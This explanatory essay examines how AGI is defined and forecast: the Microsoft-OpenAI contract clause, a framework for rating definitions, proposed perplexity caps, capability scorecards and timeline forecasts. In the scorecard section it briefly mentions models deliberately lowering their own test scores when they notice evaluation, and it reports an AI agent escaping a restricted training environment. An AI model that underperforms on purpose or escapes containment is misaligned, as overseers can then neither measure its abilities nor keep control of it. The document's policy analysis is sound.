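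虎嗅网 sensibly declines to infer a motive from this sequence, since companies have many commercial reasons to change a contract. Dates have a clear practical advantage, because nobody can dispute whether 2032 has arrived. But the new terms no longer serve the clause's purpose, because if OpenAI builds an AGI in 2029, Microsoft will have a licence to it.

### A framework for judging claims of AGI

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a method for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit for this kind of public decision. The method, DAF-AGI, does not add another definition. It rates existing ones as low, partial or high on five criteria:

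1. Can competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
2. Does the definition require breadth across fields that someone fixed in advance?
3. Does it specify whether the system must act on its own initiative?
4. Does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
5. Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

The ratings use one example of each type of definition.

| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Role of autonomy | Comparison standard | Stability |
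|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

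Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences the method is meant to show. Some of the ratings look generous. For example, the AGI score gets high ratings for its clear test and its comparison standard, although people grade many items by hand and the comparison group changes from item to item.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, which outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The audit is meant to reveal conflicts of interest even when the definition is technically good. Aguilera Briones does not treat an author's financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong.

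These questions help explain what was wrong with the Microsoft clause. At first OpenAI wrote the definition, certified whether it had been met, and stood to gain from the verdict. The 2025 panel changed who made the final decision on certification, but the definition stayed as vague as before. Even with a precise test, the clause would have needed an independent judge.

Aguilera Briones also recognises that a definition good for settling public disputes may be bad for other purposes. A definition meant to trigger protective measures should tolerate more false alarms. The amount depends on the costs. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* is the cost of missing a real danger and *p* is the probability that the danger is real, acting is worthwhile when

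*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm would be as harmful as missing a real danger, people should act when the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If missing the danger would be 99 times as harmful, they should act at 1%. A contract between two companies may reasonably require strong evidence of AGI, but a safety rule that required the same evidence would often take effect too late.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

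By October 2026, people in the industry were discussing whether to limit how intelligent models may become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that the question was widely discussed at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people as a way of preserving human control. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

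This is a conventional threshold that does not mention AGI. The argument for sharing it is that a cautious company would otherwise fall behind its rivals. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for an opening proposal, but it fairly describes what the proposal would currently forbid.

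OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist made the case for it a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* tokens, then

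log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

A lower log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. The table converts Pachocki's figures into the equivalent constant probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for the correct token |
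|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. An advantage of this idea is that nobody has to guess which abilities will appear next. Such an agreement is also urgent if recent trends continue. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take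 nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: perplexity figures from different companies are hard to compare, the measure is far removed from tests that people can act on, it does not capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

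Log-perplexities are hard to compare partly because models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their log-perplexities are 117/130 = 0.90 and 117/170 = 0.69, so only the second appears to have entered Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns of this error because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would correct the error, provided companies also tested their models on the same text.

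Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objected to basing a limit on loss because loss misses much of what makes models capable, and such a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems.

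*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's post that show how much pretraining loss can miss. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

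A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. A cap could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that at constant perplexity, open-weight models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the most advanced closed models behaved similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into other methods once pretraining was restricted.

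Companies could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing and could be one part of a good system.

### Whether a scorecard would make a better limit

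A domain scorecard would show some of the progress that perplexity misses. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). During that period, the AGI score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5. A scorecard also includes the comparison with people that OpenAI's proposal needs. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but IQ is a rank within a group of people, and no value of perplexity corresponds to a person.

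However, neither the AGI score nor DeepMind's percentiles can show how far a system exceeds the human standard, so the existing scorecards stop measuring where OpenAI's limits would begin. Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, can't legitimately go much above 93%, because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors.

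Even a scale without a maximum would not show how much each increase in score matters. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and a small rise in the score could accompany a huge change in what a system can do.

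A legal limit would also give developers near it a reason to want low scores. Scorecard designers have prepared for developers who inflate their scores, whom they catch with private questions and checks for memorisation. A developer trying to stay under the limit could instead train a model to fail selected items. The model might also lower its own score, since Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them. Independent testers would need access to the model before such training, as well as to the finished product.

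The AGI score's total would therefore make a poor limit. Separate scales without a fixed maximum, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, would work better if someone wrote hard enough questions. Pretraining loss could give an early warning, because developers can measure it before they train a model to carry out tasks. Tests of particular abilities could then determine what the finished system may be used for.

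### Dangerous abilities before AGI

Those tests would have to go beyond the domains on a scorecard. A system that helps someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if it cannot draw, follow a rhythm or remember yesterday's conversation. No scorecard discussed here has a separate domain for cyberattacks or pathogen design, and averaging such an ability with nine others would mostly hide it.

A model's weaknesses in other domains offer less protection than readers might infer from a low total score, because people can make up for them. An attacker can keep notes for a forgetful model, describe a diagram to one with poor vision, and do the laboratory work that a model without a body cannot. The danger depends on the combined ability of the person and the model. A model that supplies the one skill its user lacks may add more danger than a more general model whose skills the user already has.

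In September 2026, for example, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, as Constantin reports. Only weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI. The need for a pause depended on what the agent could do and how well people could contain it, not on whether Altman was right.

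## Forecasting AGI from a scorecard

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". As Lee points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, Benaich does not define AGI, so it is unclear how he will decide whether he was right.

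A scorecard lets forecasters ask questions with definite answers, such as whether a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by a certain date. It also shows which abilities are missing, so forecasters can consider them one at a time.

Checking a forecast against the scorecard requires someone to grade new models. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year" because of unsolved problems such as hallucination, intuitive physics and continual learning (the ability to keep learning from new experience). That year is over and they were probably right, but nobody has published a score for any model newer than GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from September 2026, still used GPT-5's domain scores to represent the most advanced AI.

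### Khoja's forecast

Adam Khoja, who co-authored the AGI score, made the best-known forecast based on it. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he later reshared the article he had written with Hiscott, he said the latest models had made him more confident in these numbers.

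Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three classes. "Business-as-usual" research makes steady improvements with known methods. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers (the basis of today's language models) did. Khoja and Hiscott expect business-as-usual research to close every gap except long-term storage.

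| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacked | Why they expect the gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 6 | Scores on spatial reasoning are rising quickly |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | The weakness is mostly in reading pictures, so better vision should fix it |
| Auditory processing | 4 | Big companies have given sound a low priority, and the voice models of a startup, Sesame AI, were well ahead of theirs |
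| Speed | 7 | Models become faster and cheaper every year at the same level of performance |
| Working memory | 6 | Models already match people on text, so sound and images should follow |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Anthropic's models hallucinated far less than OpenAI's |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Companies are working hard on it and have plausible ideas, but it needs a standard breakthrough |

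The reasoning is good for sound and speed, where known methods were already working. It is weaker for vision, where the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks this kind of understanding may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, which is plausible but does not explain why this ability had barely improved. For retrieval, they discuss only hallucination, although two of the six missing points are for fluency.

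A score above 95% requires at least six of the ten points for storage, even if the system is perfect at everything else. Khoja must therefore think there is at least a 50% chance that a model will be able to do most of the storage tasks by the end of 2028. He also has to be confident about the other gaps. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of closing in time, independently of the others, there would be only a 48% chance of all seven closing. The gaps are probably not independent, since better vision would help in several domains, and a system can miss up to four points and still pass, but 50% is still a fairly optimistic forecast.

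### A straight line through two scores

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The AGI score rose from 27% to 57% between them, or 30 points in 29 months. At the same rate, the time needed to reach 95% is

(95 − 57) × 29 / 30 ≈ 37 months

which gives September 2028. This is close to Khoja's 50% date, but the agreement means little, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Small grading errors also matter a great deal. If a stricter grader had given GPT-4 30% and GPT-5 54%, the line would reach 95% in September 2029. With 24% and 60%, it would get there in December 2027.

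The bigger problem is that GPT-5 gained points mostly in domains other than those where it still lacks them. The last column of the table shows a separate linear extrapolation for each domain.

| Domain | Points gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Points still missing | When a straight line reaches full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | January 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | Already there |
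| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | Already there |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | November 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | March 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |

Storage, retrieval and speed gained nothing, yet they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Reading, writing and mathematics contributed ten of the 30 points gained and are now at their maximum scores. Another ten came from vision and hearing, but a model can acquire a new kind of input only once. If each domain's score continued along its own linear trend, the total would be about 73% in September 2028, rather than 95%, and would level off permanently at 77% in 2032.

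That forecast is too pessimistic because the score leaves out gradual progress toward its pass marks. A model whose hallucination rate fell from 40% to 6% would gain no points for it, though it would be close to gaining four. Extrapolating results on the underlying tests makes more sense. On MindCube, the test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 59.7% fifteen months later. At that rate a model would reach the required 90% in mid-2027, more than five years before the extrapolated score for working memory as a whole reaches full marks. This extrapolation also relies on only two data points, but researchers can add more by testing other models. Grading a few of the models released since GPT-4 on the whole scorecard would help forecasters even more, and would show whether progress comes steadily or in jumps.

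### Dating an ability that scores zero

*Continual Learning*, a blog essay about the AGI score, argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can extend trends in language, vision or reasoning, but the score for long-term storage has stayed at zero, so there is no trend to extend. The essay concludes that if AGI requires continual learning and nobody understands how to achieve it, "any confident timeline for AGI is an illusion".

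GPT-4 scored zero in four domains: reasoning, vision, hearing and storage. By GPT-5, the first three had gained 17 points between them, but a forecaster with only GPT-4's scores would have had no trend for any of them. A zero therefore doesn't show whether an ability is close or far away. In 2023 engineers already knew how to build systems that processed images and sound, whereas continual learning still lacks an established method.

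Khoja and Hiscott reply that the problem is not completely opaque. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggested training a model specifically to learn from its context, or updating its weights during a conversation. Engineers have also built partial substitutes, such as having a system keep its own notes. If graders accepted these substitutes, a system could earn many of the storage points without a breakthrough.

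The essay distinguishes progress on the storage domain from continual learning. A system with good control of an external memory could make real progress on storage by saving and retrieving facts, but continual learning also requires the system to improve from experience. A high AGI score could therefore come before continual learning, and the two need separate forecasts.

The essay is right that no trend can show when a solution will come, but people can still give probabilities for events that have no trend, based on how many researchers are working on the problem and how long similar ones took. Such forecasts should usually be spread over many years. If a breakthrough were equally likely to arrive in any month, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would imply about 68% by the end of 2030. Khoja's 80% is noticeably higher, and would fit a project that mostly needs more engineering time better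 than one that needs a new idea.

### How the date moves with the definition

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI and when they will announce a "general" one. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), resolve ambiguous sentences and play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The question about general AI, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020), also requires robotic skill, such as assembling a model car. In mid-2026 the median estimates were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, about three years later.

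Some of the conditions have little to do with what most people mean by AGI. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, bet on no because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which would be hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. The date when the conditions are met may therefore depend on whether anyone chooses to build and document a system that meets them.

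Estimates also change when the definition stays the same. The median Metaculus forecast for the stricter question was April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 in October 2025, and November 2030 by mid-2026. The middle half of the mid-2026 forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so the median alone is misleadingly precise.

Another Manifold question, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses the AGI score itself. In December 2025, traders gave a 30% chance before 2029, compared with Khoja's 50%, and a 60% chance before 2032. With only 11 traders, this is weak evidence that Khoja is too optimistic. The rules also require someone to announce the score within six months of the model's release. If nobody grades a qualifying system in time, the market could resolve as if it had not qualified.

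A related market, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses the score to define AGI and lists events that might happen first. One option was that OpenAI would declare AGI as defined in its agreement with Microsoft. That declaration can no longer happen under the companies' new terms, but the score-based definition still works.

The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the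 panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's median date is 2050. Since this date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, two other language and exam tests, and an Atari game | September 2027 |
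| Khoja | A released model has an AGI score above 95% | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Manifold | The same, with the score announced within six months | 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Harder tests, plus robotic skill | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AGI score falls between the extremes. It is less demanding than the expert panel's definition because it leaves out professional know-how and cost. But a system could replace many office workers and still lose points for failing to repeat a rhythm.

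### Scorecards and the length of tasks

Many forecasters follow a different measure, METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before an AI system's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50% or 80%. The measure has no maximum and has results for many models, so forecasters can fit a trend to it, which they can't do with only two AGI scores. ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, and every 135 days in 2025.

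Extrapolating the trend has been more accurate than many people's judgement. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but at greenblatt's doubling times, reaching eight hours would take another six to nine months, assuming that the 80% measure grows as fast as the 50% one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts, with superforecasters underestimating progress the most.

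Even a good trend can't give a forecast without an endpoint. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear how long a task AI would have to complete to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They also noted strong disagreement about how sharply the task-length trend should curve upward. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

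By November the same group was much more alarmed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They now expect an AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the expert panel's, yet the panel's median date is 2050. So differing definitions explain only part of the spread in AGI forecasts. The groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve, and the panel answered six months earlier.

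Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. It does not show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to a system that is better than people at everything else, which might require data from other fields that are slow to collect. Grading new models on a scorecard can help check whether progress in AI research carries over to other abilities. If AI research is speeding up and the gains do carry over, scores for storage, vision and hearing should start to rise faster too.
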